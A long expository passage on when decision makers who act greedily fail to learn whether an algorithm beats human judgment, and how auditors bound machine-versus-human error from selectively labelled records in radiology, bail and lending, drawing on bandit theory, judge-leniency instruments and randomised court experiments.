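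Harrison and colleagues worked out a case in which a greedy seller gets stuck while still unsure which of two theories is true. The chance of a sale at price x is 1.4 − 0.9x under the first theory and 0.8 − 0.3x under the second, so the best prices are 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is one half under both theories, so the seller can't learn from his sales which is true. A greedy seller charges exactly 1 if he gives the second theory a probability of two thirds, and his belief then stops changing. His belief also cannot jump past two thirds. If he starts by giving each theory a probability of 50%, he is certain to end up at two thirds if the second theory is true, and has a 50% chance of ending up there if the first is true.

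A seller who prices greedily sometimes still learns the truth. In another of their examples, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as belief passes 54%, so the seller skips the uninformative price of 0.95 and learns the truth quickly. The radiologist with the program switched off is in a worse position than either seller, because as long as her belief keeps it off, her own results give no information about it. The same problem can arise with more than two theories. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, found that a decision maker who estimates an unknown quantity and acts on the estimate can settle on a wrong value that the results of her choices never correct.

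Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, found the same bias in organisations, which tend to repeat whatever has worked. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and would never again sit on a cold one. The effect biases people against new and risky options even if they don't dislike novelty or risk. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains why. People discover that they have overrated an option because they keep using it, but they stop using options they underrate and so don't discover the mistake. The bias remains even if they use those options less often instead of stopping, and most Bayesian learners have it too.

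Denrell and March also found that slower learning reduces the bias but makes people more likely to persist with bad options. The radiologist loses little by learning slowly. If she credits the program with ten points at the start, the chance that she ever drops it when it is the better option falls from about 30% to 2.5%. If the program is right only 60% of the time, she keeps it about six cases longer on average and makes roughly one extra error as a result.

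If she invents those ten points, she is exploring, because she will sometimes follow the program when she expects it to do worse than she would. But the points could also come from evidence. If a published trial found that the program was right in 42 of 50 comparable cases, she could include those cases in its record and start with ten points. She would still be greedy, but much less likely to get stuck.

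### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues found a general test for whether a greedy chooser will get stuck. The chooser starts with a set of theories, one of which is true. Each theory specifies an average result for every option. For each new case, she takes the theory that best fits her results so far and picks the option with the best average under that theory.

A decoy is a false theory that ranks the wrong option first but predicts that option's average result correctly. As long as the statistician chooses that option, her results match the decoy's prediction, so they give her no reason to doubt it. A problem without decoys is called self-identifiable, because knowing the true average of any inferior option would be enough for her to tell that it was not the best.

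In the radiologist example, suppose the only two theories are that the program is right 90% of the time and that it is right 60% of the time.

| Program's true accuracy | Inferior option | Can its own results show that it is inferior? | What happens to a greedy supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | deciding by herself (80%) | no, because she would also be right 80% of the time if the program were right only 60% | she may switch the program off for good |
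| 60% | following the program | yes, because 60% is below her own 80% | she finds out and stops using it |

In the first row, the theory that the program is right 60% of the time is a decoy. The second row has no decoy, because the theory that the program is right 90% of the time gives a false prediction for the option that would be best if the theory were true.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that a greedy chooser learns from any starting data if there is no decoy. If there are K options and she starts with T₀ trial cases, her expected regret after t cases is at most

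T₀ + (K ÷ Γ)² × O(log t)

Here Γ is the smallest error that any false theory makes about any option it gets wrong, and O(log t) means at most a constant times the logarithm of t. In the second row of the table, Γ is 0.3. The idea of the proof is that once she has chosen an inferior option often enough, its observed average is so close to the true value that every theory with a different value fits the data badly. The theory she uses must therefore be right about that option. Since there are no decoys, any such theory ranks another option first, so she stops choosing the inferior one.

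If there is a decoy and she starts with one trial of each option, she has some chance of choosing the wrong option in every later case. This happens if the early trials of the other options look as the decoy predicts and the average result of the option that is best under the decoy stays close to its true value forever. Each event has a positive probability, and they are independent because they concern different options, so the probability of both is also positive. Her expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of cases.

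The theorem shows only that this chance is above zero, and the paper's general lower bound can be extremely small. In the radiologist's five-case trial, the chance is at least 8%. Averaged over many radiologists in her position, that means at least 0.8 extra errors per 100 cases, and the entire loss falls on the patients of the unlucky ones.

The theorem's positive result is little help to a supervisor. Slivkins and colleagues show that without decoys, any method that avoids options it has already identified as inferior will also succeed, so the success is not specific to greedy choice. The radiologist can't learn anything about the program from her own record. A good program therefore has no decoy only if she has ruled out, before starting, that it could be worse than she is, and in that case she has no need to learn which is better.

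### A few tries for the same patient

A doctor may be willing to try the program on a patient for that patient's own later benefit. If the doctor will see the patient five times, trying the program at the first visit could improve the other four. This seems much easier to justify than using one patient to help others, and trials across many patients might together provide enough evidence to judge the program.

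Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) found in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that the experiments people run for their own benefit don't add up to enough exploration. In their model, people arrive one after another, and each makes a fixed number of decisions between two options of unknown quality. Each person sees all earlier results and experiments only as far as it helps with their own decisions. Using an option carries a small penalty, and people may do nothing instead. For any fixed number of decisions per person, there is some chance that everyone gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries. This holds whether people care about the total of their results, the best one or the worst one.

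Even a perfect statistician can get stuck when each patient has only a few visits. Trying the program at the first of five visits loses an expected 0.2 − 0.3b correct decisions, where b is the believed probability that the program is the good one, and the other four visits can gain at most 0.4b from the trial. If b is below about 29%, the trial can't be worthwhile for that patient. A single error lowers b from 50% to 20%. Every later patient inherits this record, and none has enough visits to make another trial worthwhile.

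### When varied cases do the exploring

Differences between real cases can provide some of the exploration. In a contextual bandit, the chooser first sees a description of each case, such as the patient's age and the size of the mass. She estimates how each option's results depend on these features and picks the option that looks better for that case.

Suppose the program's lead over the radiologist is θ × x, where x is how far the patient's breast density is above or below average. If θ is positive, the program does better than the radiologist on patients with above-average density. If she wrongly thinks θ is negative, she uses the program on patients with below-average density. It does worse than her there, and because she knows the lead is proportional to x, she can infer that it does better on the other patients. As long as her estimate of θ is not zero, she keeps using the program on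 some patients and learning from them.

This changes if the lead is c + θ × x, where c is the program's lead on an average patient. After some bad luck, her estimate of c may be so low that the program looks worse for every patient she could see. She then stops using it, no matter how varied her patients are.

Bastani and colleagues proved that a greedy chooser with two options can learn as fast as any method, up to a constant factor, if the cases satisfy a condition they call covariate diversity. If X is the list of features and u is any list of weights, the condition is

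smallest eigenvalue of E[X·Xᵀ, counting only cases where Xᵀu ≥ 0] ≥ λ₀ > 0

The condition requires that if she divides the cases by any weighted sum of their features, those on the chosen side still vary in every direction. Each option then keeps getting a varied set of cases. The condition fails if the model includes a constant such as c, because a constant is the same for every patient and can put them all on one side. But a supervisor who asks whether the program is better overall wants to know c.

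*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows that greedy choice can succeed under weaker conditions. An adversary may choose the cases, as long as a little random noise then shifts every feature. If the same coefficients apply to all the options, greedy choice succeeds with no starting data. If each option has its own coefficients, as a human and a machine presumably would, it needs a "warm start" of some observations of each option. The number needed depends on the problem but not on how many cases will follow. With too few, greedy choice has a constant chance of failing permanently on some simple problems.

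*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* shows that, with similar noise, greedy choice does nearly as well as the best possible method on every problem of this type. Bastani and colleagues also cite a test in which greedy choice beat a wide range of methods on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

Hospitals and courts probably do not meet the conditions of these theorems. Patients and defendants vary, but not freely in every feature. A defendant with no earlier case, for example, cannot have missed an earlier court date. The straight-line rule is also a strong assumption, because a program may work well on images from one scanner and fail on images from another. Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys return if the statistician knows only that similar cases give similar results, because she can then infer too little about cases very different from those she has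 seen.

The theorems also assume that the chooser sees a result after every choice. This may be realistic when choosing between two drugs, since the patient's later health shows how well the chosen one worked. Kannan and colleagues mention parole and lending as motivation, but denying someone parole or a loan produces no result to learn from.

Bastani and colleagues offer a method, Greedy-First, that starts out greedy and keeps testing whether each option has received varied enough cases for its estimates to improve at the proper rate. If not, it starts to explore. A radiologist who is not allowed to explore could still run the test. If it failed, she would know that the program's poor record rests on too few cases, or on cases that are too similar.

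### Why the bandit model does not end in false trust

In the simple bandit, the radiologist may abandon a good program, but she cannot keep a bad one forever, because she sees every error it makes while she follows it. A program that is right 60% of the time fails the five-case trial about two times in three. If it passes, it loses a point per case on average, so she is certain to drop it eventually.

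The loan officer in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model could become certain that a bad program was good because she did not see all its errors. In every 1,000 cases, she saw the 100 defaults among the 550 loans the program granted, but not the 300 good borrowers it rejected. In a bandit problem, she would see all 400 errors.

De Véricourt and Gurkan's officer also weighed her evidence wrongly, but even a perfect statistician could draw the wrong conclusion from the same loan book if she had less background information. The program refused 450 people. If 300 of them would have repaid, it was right in 600 cases out of 1,000. If only 50 would have repaid, it was right in 850, which beats an officer who is right 80% of the time. The records of the 550 loans it approved are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the statistician would need other information, such as the share of all applicants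 who would repay. So selective verification creates decoys that favour the machine, and a greedy supervisor can follow one indefinitely.

The theorem of Slivkins and colleagues does not cover this situation, because they exclude problems in which the chooser doesn't see the result of her choice. A supervisor who sees the result of every decision risks only wrongly rejecting a good machine, but if she sees results after only one kind of decision, she also risks trusting a bad one.

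### How little exploration would be enough

A little exploration would free the radiologist from the simple trap. Suppose that after dropping the program she tries it again on the 10th case, the 20th, the 40th, and so on. If it is right only 60% of the time, she uses it ten more times in the next 10,000 cases and makes about two extra errors. If it is the better program and got three of its first five cases right, it needs five successes in a row to return to an average of 80%, and it has a 59% chance of doing so by the 160th case. Because the trials never stop, its average must eventually approach 90%, so she is certain to return to it.

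Harrison and colleagues found two similarly cheap fixes for the greedy seller. He can avoid all prices close to the uninformative one, or he can charge a fixed test price whenever his belief nears the point where learning stops. With either rule, his total expected loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many customers he has. In their straight-line example with 2,000 customers, the best version of the second rule cost him about the profit from four or five sales opportunities.

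A doctor or judge can't simply adopt such a rule, since it still means choosing the worse-looking option for somebody. But the expected harm can be made very small by restricting the experiment to borderline cases. Let M be the harm of a missed cancer and F the harm of a needless biopsy, so that the action threshold r is F ÷ (M + F). If the probability of cancer, q, is below r, the expected loss from ordering a biopsy anyway is

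(M + F) × (r − q)

With the earlier threshold of 25%, M + F is 4F. A biopsy at q = 23% has an expected loss of 0.08 of a needless biopsy, compared with 0.8 at q = 5%. If the radiologist biopsied a random half of the masses between 23% and 25%, every 100 of these extra biopsies would do about as much net harm as four needless ones. Halving the width of this band halves the number of biopsies she learns from but cuts the total harm to a quarter.

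A clinic would need to randomise only the masses just below the threshold, and a court only the defendants just above it. Such a design might get ethics approval and patients' consent in medicine, but bail law does not allow it.

The radiologist's doubts about the program can make a case borderline. In the earlier example with a 25% threshold, a mass that she finds suspicious and the program does not flag has a 10% chance of being cancer if the program is the better one and a 40% chance if it is the worse one. If her belief in the better program is 50%, the average chance is 25%, which equals the threshold, so a biopsy has no expected loss. The expected loss is equivalent to 0.12 needless biopsies at a belief of 60% and about 0.59 at 99%. The expected loss from such experiments is therefore smallest when she is undecided between the two programs. If she has the better one, about 20 of these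 biopsies would take her belief from 50% to 99%, on average.

Another approach is to limit the total loss. Bastani and colleagues describe research on conservative bandits, which explore only while their regret stays below a limit set by an existing way of deciding. Suppose the radiologist may lose at most 1% of the correct decisions she would have made alone, or 0.8 per 100 cases. If she is sure that the program is right at least 60% of the time, she loses at most 0.2 correct decisions per trial on average, so she can try it four times per 100 cases. After 500 cases she would have tried it 20 times, and the chance that the better program's average was still below 80% would be about 4%.

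This rule limits the total harm to patients but not the harm to any one of them. A patient could still get a decision that looked clearly wrong, provided this happened rarely. Randomising only borderline cases protects each patient, but the total harm may keep growing while the experiment continues. A careful design would use both limits.

Neither limit makes it easy to learn about the clear cases. If the radiologist and the program both confidently miss the same subtle cancers, their combined estimate for those masses is far below the threshold, so an experiment on borderline cases never includes them. A good result on borderline masses also doesn't show that the program is safe on the rest, since the program may make rare but glaring errors on masses that any radiologist would get right.

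The clear cases also contain most of the evidence. At 20% prevalence, she and the better program would both classify 580 of 1,000 masses as harmless, and 4 of those (0.7%) would be cancers. With the worse program, they would agree on 400, and 16 of those (4%) would be cancers. If she biopsied only masses that both considered harmless, she would need about 210 biopsies on average to go from 50% to 99% certain that she had the better program, and only one or two would find a cancer.

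## Comparing machine and human from past records

Courts, hospitals and banks keep records of decisions that people made before any machine advised them. An auditor can run a machine on these records and compare its decisions with the human ones. Because of selective verification, the comparison often limits how much better or worse the machine could be but doesn't show which it is.

### A thousand defendants

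Suppose a judge decided 1,000 bail cases, releasing 700 defendants and detaining 300. Of the 700 released, 105 failed, meaning they missed court or committed a new crime. The auditor runs a machine on the same files and finds that it would also have detained 300 people, but not the same 300.

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would release | 600, of whom 60 failed | 100, outcome unknown |
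| Machine would detain | 100, of whom 45 failed | 200, outcome unknown |

Among the 700 released defendants, the machine would have made 115 errors, releasing 60 people who failed and detaining 55 who did not. Nobody knows how the other 300 would have behaved. The machine's error rate over all 1,000 cases is 11.5% if they would all have done what it predicted, and 41.5% if they would all have done the opposite. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 22% to 80%. These bounds are the lowest and highest values consistent with the files. More files from the same judge would not narrow them, because the same share of outcomes would be missing.

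The judge's error rate is between 10.5% and 40.5%, since he released 105 people who failed and may have detained up to 300 needlessly. Subtracting one range from the other gives anything from 290 fewer errors for the machine than for the judge to 310 more. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that this range is wider than it needs to be. If the judge and the machine would both detain someone, they are both right or both wrong, so the 200 people they would both detain don't affect the difference between their error counts.

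That leaves the 200 cases where they disagree. In the 100 where the judge released the defendant, the machine makes 55 errors and the judge 45. Let u be the share of the other 100, whom the judge detained, who would have failed if released. Then

machine's errors − judge's errors = 55 − 45 + 100u − 100(1 − u) = 200u − 90

So the machine makes between 90 fewer and 110 more errors than the judge, and it is better if u is below 45%. The threshold is 45% because the machine would replace 100 of the judge's detainees with 100 people the judge released, 45% of whom failed. Because the machine detains as many people as the judge, the threshold stays at 45% even if freeing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. If the two detained different numbers, the threshold would depend on how the two errors are weighted, which is a good reason to compare them at the same detention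 rate.

The files allow a comparison only between the human alone and the machine alone, because they don't show what the judge would have done after reading the machine's advice. Guerdan and colleagues note that bounds tend to be useless when the new way of deciding also uses unrecorded information, as a judge advised by a machine would. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising whether the judge receives the advice.

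### If the files record everything that matters

The simplest way to estimate u is to look at released defendants whose files match those of the 100. Suppose 20% of them failed. If the detained defendants would have failed at the same rate, the machine would have made 50 fewer errors than the judge. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random. It means that among people with the same recorded facts, those whose outcomes are known are typical of the rest. The corrected figures in the earlier cancer-screening example relied on it too.

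But a judge sees more than the file. A defendant may threaten a witness in the courtroom, or a relative may turn up to vouch for him. If the judge detained some people and released others with identical files for reasons like these, the detained people were probably riskier than the released ones, and the estimate overstates the machine's performance.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting whether patients will recover neurologically. For some patients, nobody ever observes whether they would have recovered. Which patients these are depends on the prognosis that the machine is supposed to support, and may also depend on things doctors noticed at the bedside but did not write down. The paper concludes that the assumptions needed to fill in the missing outcomes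 are hard to justify in that situation.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even if the files contain everything the experts knew. If judges detained every defendant with a certain record, there are no similar released defendants to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to fill such gaps. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the idea, if several decision makers consistently reject a kind of case, the researcher assumes that it would have turned out badly. That assumption may be reasonable for training a machine, but in a comparison between machine and human it counts the humans as right in every one of those cases.

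### Lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many people they release. If a court assigns cases by rotation, lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants, so a lenient judge's files include outcomes for the kinds of defendants a strict judge would not release. *The Selective Labels Problem* used this to develop a method called contraction.

Suppose the judge in the example has a more lenient colleague who received 1,000 similar cases and released 900 defendants, 171 of whom failed. The auditor runs the machine on both judges' case files.

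| Judge | Machine's decision | Judge released | Failed after release | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | release (700) | 600 | 60 | 100 |
| Strict | detain (300) | 100 | 45 | 200 |
| Lenient | release (700) | 660 | 69 | 40 |
| Lenient | detain (300) | 240 | 102 | 60 |

To apply contraction, the auditor uses the machine's risk scores to rank the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. He then counts the riskiest 200 as detained, which leaves 700 released, the same number as the strict judge released. If 90 of those 200 had failed, 81 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 105. The auditor doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because all 900 people were released. The strict judge detained 200 more people than the lenient judge and had 66 fewer failures, while the machine would have prevented 90 failures with the same number of extra detentions.

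This measures a machine that works after the lenient judge and never reconsiders the 100 people he detained. A machine deciding by itself would free 40 of them. To keep the total at 700, it would detain 40 more of the people he released, 12 of whom failed. That would leave 69 known failures, plus between 0 and 40 among the 40 it freed, for a total of 69 to 109. The contraction figure of 81 is one value in that range, and the top of the range is slightly worse than the strict judge's record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) makes the same criticism in general terms.

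Contraction also can't assess a machine that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. It evaluates the machine on only that judge's cases, which leaves most of the court's files unused.

### Leniency as an instrument

Economists learn more from the same differences between judges by treating the judge's identity as an instrument. An instrument affects who gets a treatment, in this case release, but has no other connection with the outcome.

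In the example, each judge has 700 defendants whom the machine would release. The court assigned defendants by rotation, so about the same number in each group of 700 would fail if all were released. According to the lenient judge's files, that number is between 69 and 109. In the strict judge's group, 60 are known to have failed, so between 9 and 49 of his 100 unknown cases would have failed too. Therefore u is between 9% and 49%, and the machine could make anywhere from 72 fewer errors than the strict judge to 8 more.

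A third judge's records could settle the question. If she had released 680 of her 700 such defendants and 74 of those released had failed, at most 94 of the 700 would fail if all were released. Then u would be at most 34%, and the machine would certainly be better. Rambachan and colleagues calculate such bounds separately for each combination of recorded facts, building on work by the economist Charles Manski.

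Some economists extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In the example, 10.5% of all defendants fail when a judge releases 70% of them, and 17.1% fail when a judge releases 90%. A straight line through those points gives 20.4% at full release. This estimate assumes that the last 100 people are no riskier than the 200 before them, although even the lenient judge detained them.

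The method fails if judges don't receive similar cases, for example if one judge always works the night when the police bring in drunk drivers. It also fails if a judge influences defendants in some way other than by releasing or detaining them. For example, a strict judge may attach harsher conditions to release, such as weekly reporting, which may change how defendants behave.

Economists who use judges' leniency usually assume monotonicity, meaning that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge releases. This requires judges to rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release. Statistical tests often reject monotonicity, and so does evidence from panels where several judges rule on the same case. However, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, prove that bounds on pretrial misconduct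 don't need monotonicity and wouldn't become narrower with it. This is because a detained defendant cannot commit pretrial misconduct, so one of his two possible outcomes is already known.

Kolesár and colleagues applied their method to bail judges in New York City. Their bounds on what would happen if the city released everyone were informative, and suggested that the newly released would fail more often than the people judges already release. They also considered a quota that would make the strictest 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10%. The data alone put no bounds on how often people newly released under the quota would fail, because judges might fill it with defendants whom no judge had ever released. To get useful bounds, they had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, which they based on data from judicial panels in São Paulo.

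The same distinction applies to machines. An auditor can tell from a machine's scores whom it would release if it made the decisions itself. But if the court only tells its judges to follow the machine more often, the judges choose which recommendations to accept, and past records can't show which ones they would choose.

In real courts, chance variation would make the figures above less precise. A judge with 1,000 cases and 105 failures could easily have had 20 more or fewer failures by chance. According to *Leniency Designs* (2025), two-stage least squares, the standard method for estimating effects with an instrument, works well only when there are few decision makers. With many, each judge's measured leniency partly reflects chance features of the cases under study, which biases the estimate. The paper recommends an estimator that avoids this bias.

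### Limiting what the judge could have known

An auditor without a useful range of judges can still choose something between assuming nothing and assuming that the files are complete. Rambachan and colleagues let the auditor set limits on how different the detained and the released can be. If x stands for the recorded facts, the assumption is

lower limit ≤ P(fail | detained, x) − P(fail | released, x) ≤ upper limit

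In the example, released defendants with the same files failed 20% of the time. If the detained defendants' rate, u, was within 15 percentage points of that, it was between 5% and 35%, and the machine makes between 20 and 80 fewer errors than the judge. The auditor can also work backwards from the break-even point, where u is 45%, to show that the machine is better unless the detained were more than 25 points riskier than the released. Readers can then decide whether the judge could have known enough to pick out defendants who were that much riskier.

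The files cannot confirm the limit, but they allow a rough check. An analyst can measure how much the failure rate varies with a recorded fact, such as earlier missed court dates, among released defendants who are otherwise alike. If the most informative recorded fact shifts the rate by 10 points, it would be surprising if impressions from a short hearing shifted it by 25 points.

Rambachan and colleagues tried this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded information, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how much unrecorded information it would take to erase this difference.

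The limits can also come from a proxy, a related outcome that is known for everyone. For a refused applicant, this might be whether she defaulted on another loan. How useful a proxy is depends on how closely it is related to the missing outcome. For example, someone who pays her phone bill on time may still be unable to repay a mortgage.

### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known attempt to beat human decision makers on their own records is a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, published in final form in 2018. It used data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model built from decision trees on the files of released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were then supposed to consider under New York law.

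One finding requires no assumption about the people in jail. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the machine ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. The judges apparently saw many very risky defendants as ordinary ones. They may still have chosen well within that group, if the defendants they detained were even riskier.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main results come from a simulation in which the machine decides all the cases. The machine could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for detained defendants from those of similar released ones, which assumes that the files are complete.

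The study therefore also used contraction, which takes advantage of the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. If the machine chose additional people to detain from among those the most lenient judges had released, it could match the stricter judges' reduction in crime with 48.2% as many extra detentions. With the same number of extra detentions, its reduction would be 75.8% larger. I find this more persuasive than the headline figures because the outcomes are real, but it covers only the defendants on whom lenient and strict judges differ, not those whom even the lenient judges detained.

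### Judges with other aims

All these comparisons count a decision as an error if it doesn't fit the outcome the machine predicts, but a judge may have had other aims. In the example, suppose 30 of the 100 defendants whom only the machine would detain were single parents. The judge may have known they were likely to miss a court date and released them anyway for their children's sake. If so, he didn't predict wrongly, and a machine that would have jailed them is not obviously better.

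Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this objection by considering that judges might care especially about violent crime or racial inequality. They found that the machine could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for aims that the data can measure, but the files don't record a judge's concern about a defendant's children.

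Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any consistent set of aims could explain a judge's decisions. The judge may weigh the two kinds of error however he likes, and differently for different charges. But if age matters to him only because it helps predict failure, then for a given charge, the people he releases from one age group should not be riskier than the people he detains from another.

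The bounds from judge leniency make this testable. If 40% of the young defendants a judge released failed, and at most 30% of the older ones he detained would have failed, no weighting of errors can explain his choices, so he must have misjudged the risk. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes about risk, and that replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where such mistakes occur would improve on current practice. The test assumes that a defendant's age doesn't affect how the judge weighs errors. A judge who is deliberately lenient towards the young would fail it without misjudging risk.

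### One doctor against the machine's curve

Comparing the machine with the average human hides large differences in skill between humans. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) decide separately for each doctor whether the machine should take over.

A machine that produces a risk score raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Each threshold gives a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity), and plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives the machine's ROC curve. A doctor's yes-or-no decisions give a single point on the same graph. If her point lies below the curve, some threshold lets the machine catch more cases with no more false alarms.

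Applying this test to the average doctor would be a mistake. Suppose the machine's curve passes through a sensitivity of 50% at 10% false alarms, 78% at 30% and 90% at 50%. A relaxed doctor operates at the 10% point and a cautious one at the 50% point, so each is as good as the machine. Their average is a sensitivity of 70% at 30% false alarms, well below the curve. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the machine's predictions were more informative than the doctors' judgments, when the doctors differed only in how many false alarms they accepted.

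Feng and colleagues used records of free check-ups for couples planning a pregnancy in 31 Chinese provinces. The records include the doctors' judgments of whether a pregnancy would be risky and how the pregnancies ended. Outcomes in these records don't depend on the doctor ordering a test, so selective verification is much less of a problem than in a bail court. The doctors usually saw their next patients before learning how earlier pregnancies turned out, so an auditor can learn more about their accuracy than they could from their own practice.

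The main difficulty is that a typical doctor had only about 400 diagnoses. If one pregnancy in twenty ended badly, those would include 20 bad outcomes, and a doctor whose true sensitivity was 50% could easily catch from 6 to 14 of them. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced a doctor only if they were 95% certain that she was below the curve.

By this standard the machine outperformed 46.1% of the doctors, although its own performance was modest. The area under its curve was just above 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On separate data, replacing those doctors with the machine and keeping the others raised sensitivity by 46.6% and cut the false-alarm rate by 10.1%. The machine replaced 51.2% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics, compared with 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals.

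The test assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to all her patients. A doctor who is deliberately more cautious with some of them is equivalent to two doctors at different points on the curve, so her average falls below it for the same reason as before.

In a court, the judge's point is also unknown. The strict judge in the example could have a sensitivity from 0 to 74%. His lenient colleague's files narrow this range to 39% to 61%, but the test would still have to compare the curve with a region instead of a point.

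### Accuracy and fairness together

Two papers from 2026 extend these bounds to questions that require more than an overall error rate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a rule in use could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair between them. Similarly, American employment law prohibits a hiring procedure with unequal effects, even one justified by business needs, if another procedure would serve the employer as well with less discriminatory impact.

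A rule is on the fairness–accuracy frontier if no other rule can reduce either group's errors, or the unfairness between the groups, without making another of the three worse. When outcomes are missing, both the current rule's errors and the frontier are uncertain. Liu and colleagues make the problem manageable by measuring unfairness as the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which the auditor can compute without the missing outcomes.

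The missing outcomes can sometimes be harmless. Suppose loan officers granted 80% of applications of a certain type, and 90% of those borrowers repaid. Then at least 72% of all such applicants would repay, even if everyone the officers refused would have defaulted. A rule that refuses this type therefore makes more errors than one that accepts it, regardless of how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If this holds in both groups and the type is equally common in each, accepting it reduces both groups' errors and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

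Liu and colleagues test whether a yes-or-no rule would be on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it would not, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that a better rule exists without assuming anything about why some outcomes are missing. For other ways of measuring errors and fairness, they locate the frontier only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random. The rules they compare use only recorded facts, so the result can show that one machine should replace another, but not that a machine should replace a judge who knows facts that were not recorded. Their software and applications to real data are still in development.

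### The worst errors

A machine that predicts well on average can still make a few terrible predictions, such as giving a near-zero risk to someone who goes on to commit a serious crime. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) derives bounds on conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

Even unlimited records may not show which of two programs is safer in this sense. Suppose a bank lent to 250 of 1,000 applicants, half of the borrowers defaulted, and nothing in the files distinguishes one applicant from another. One program predicts that everyone will repay and the other that everyone will default, so each was wrong about 125 borrowers. If all 750 refused applicants would have repaid, the first program is wrong in 25% of its worst 500 cases and the second is wrong in all 500. If all 750 would have defaulted, the figures are reversed.

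To narrow the bounds, Mansouri limits how far the odds of an outcome may differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded facts. The auditor chooses the limit, a factor called Γ. If half of the observed cases turned out badly and Γ is 2, between a third and two thirds of the hidden cases would turn out badly. In the court example, the odds of failure were 1 to 4 for the released lookalikes. The break-even odds are 9 to 11, about 3.3 times as high, so the machine is better for any Γ below that.

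Mansouri's method makes it newly possible to certify that a program's worst-case losses stay below a set limit in every scenario consistent with the records and the chosen Γ. If the bounds are too wide for that, the method ranks the missing outcomes to look for, putting first those that are most uncertain and would change the size of the loss most, relative to the cost of finding them out. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when outcomes were chosen at random. The ranking is optimal only for a particular program and definition of a large loss.

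A hospital could use such a list to trace former patients who were later treated elsewhere, because their outcomes are recorded somewhere. A court has no such outcomes to trace for the people it detained.

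## Court experiments that randomise the advice and leave the decision to the judge

Past records can't show whether a machine's advice would have helped judges, because they cover decisions made without it. A court can find out by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the machine's recommendation. Bail law allows this because the judge still decides every case as he thinks right.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose study appeared in final form in September 2025, use this design to compare three ways of deciding: the judge without the recommendation (human-alone), the judge with it (human-with-machine), and the machine by itself (machine-alone). The machine never decides a case, but the researchers know what it recommended in all of them, so they can also learn something about machine-alone decisions.

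### How the missing outcomes cancel

Suppose a court hides the advice in 1,000 cases and shows it in another 1,000. The figures are invented, and "failed" again means missing court or committing a new crime.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then failed | 150 | 140 |
| Released without bail, behaved well | 600 | 630 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 230 |

A judge can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves, which the court records, or by setting bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, which nobody can observe.

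Let G be the number in each group who would behave well if the court released everyone without bail. Because defendants were assigned at random, G is the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. The judge set needless bail for G − 600 people when the advice was hidden and for G − 630 when he saw it, so he set 30 fewer needless bails with the advice, whatever the value of G. He also released 10 fewer people who failed, so the advice prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

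G could be anything from 630 to 850. The judge's error rate is therefore between 18% and 40% without the advice and between 14% and 36% with it, but whatever the value of G, the rate is four points lower with the advice.

The two kinds of error need not count equally. If a needless bail is c times as bad as releasing someone who fails, then

change in weighted errors = (f₁ − f₀) − c × (g₁ − g₀)

Here f is the share of all cases in which the judge released someone who failed, and g is the share in which he released someone who behaved well. The subscript is 1 when he saw the advice and 0 when he didn't. A court can observe all four quantities.

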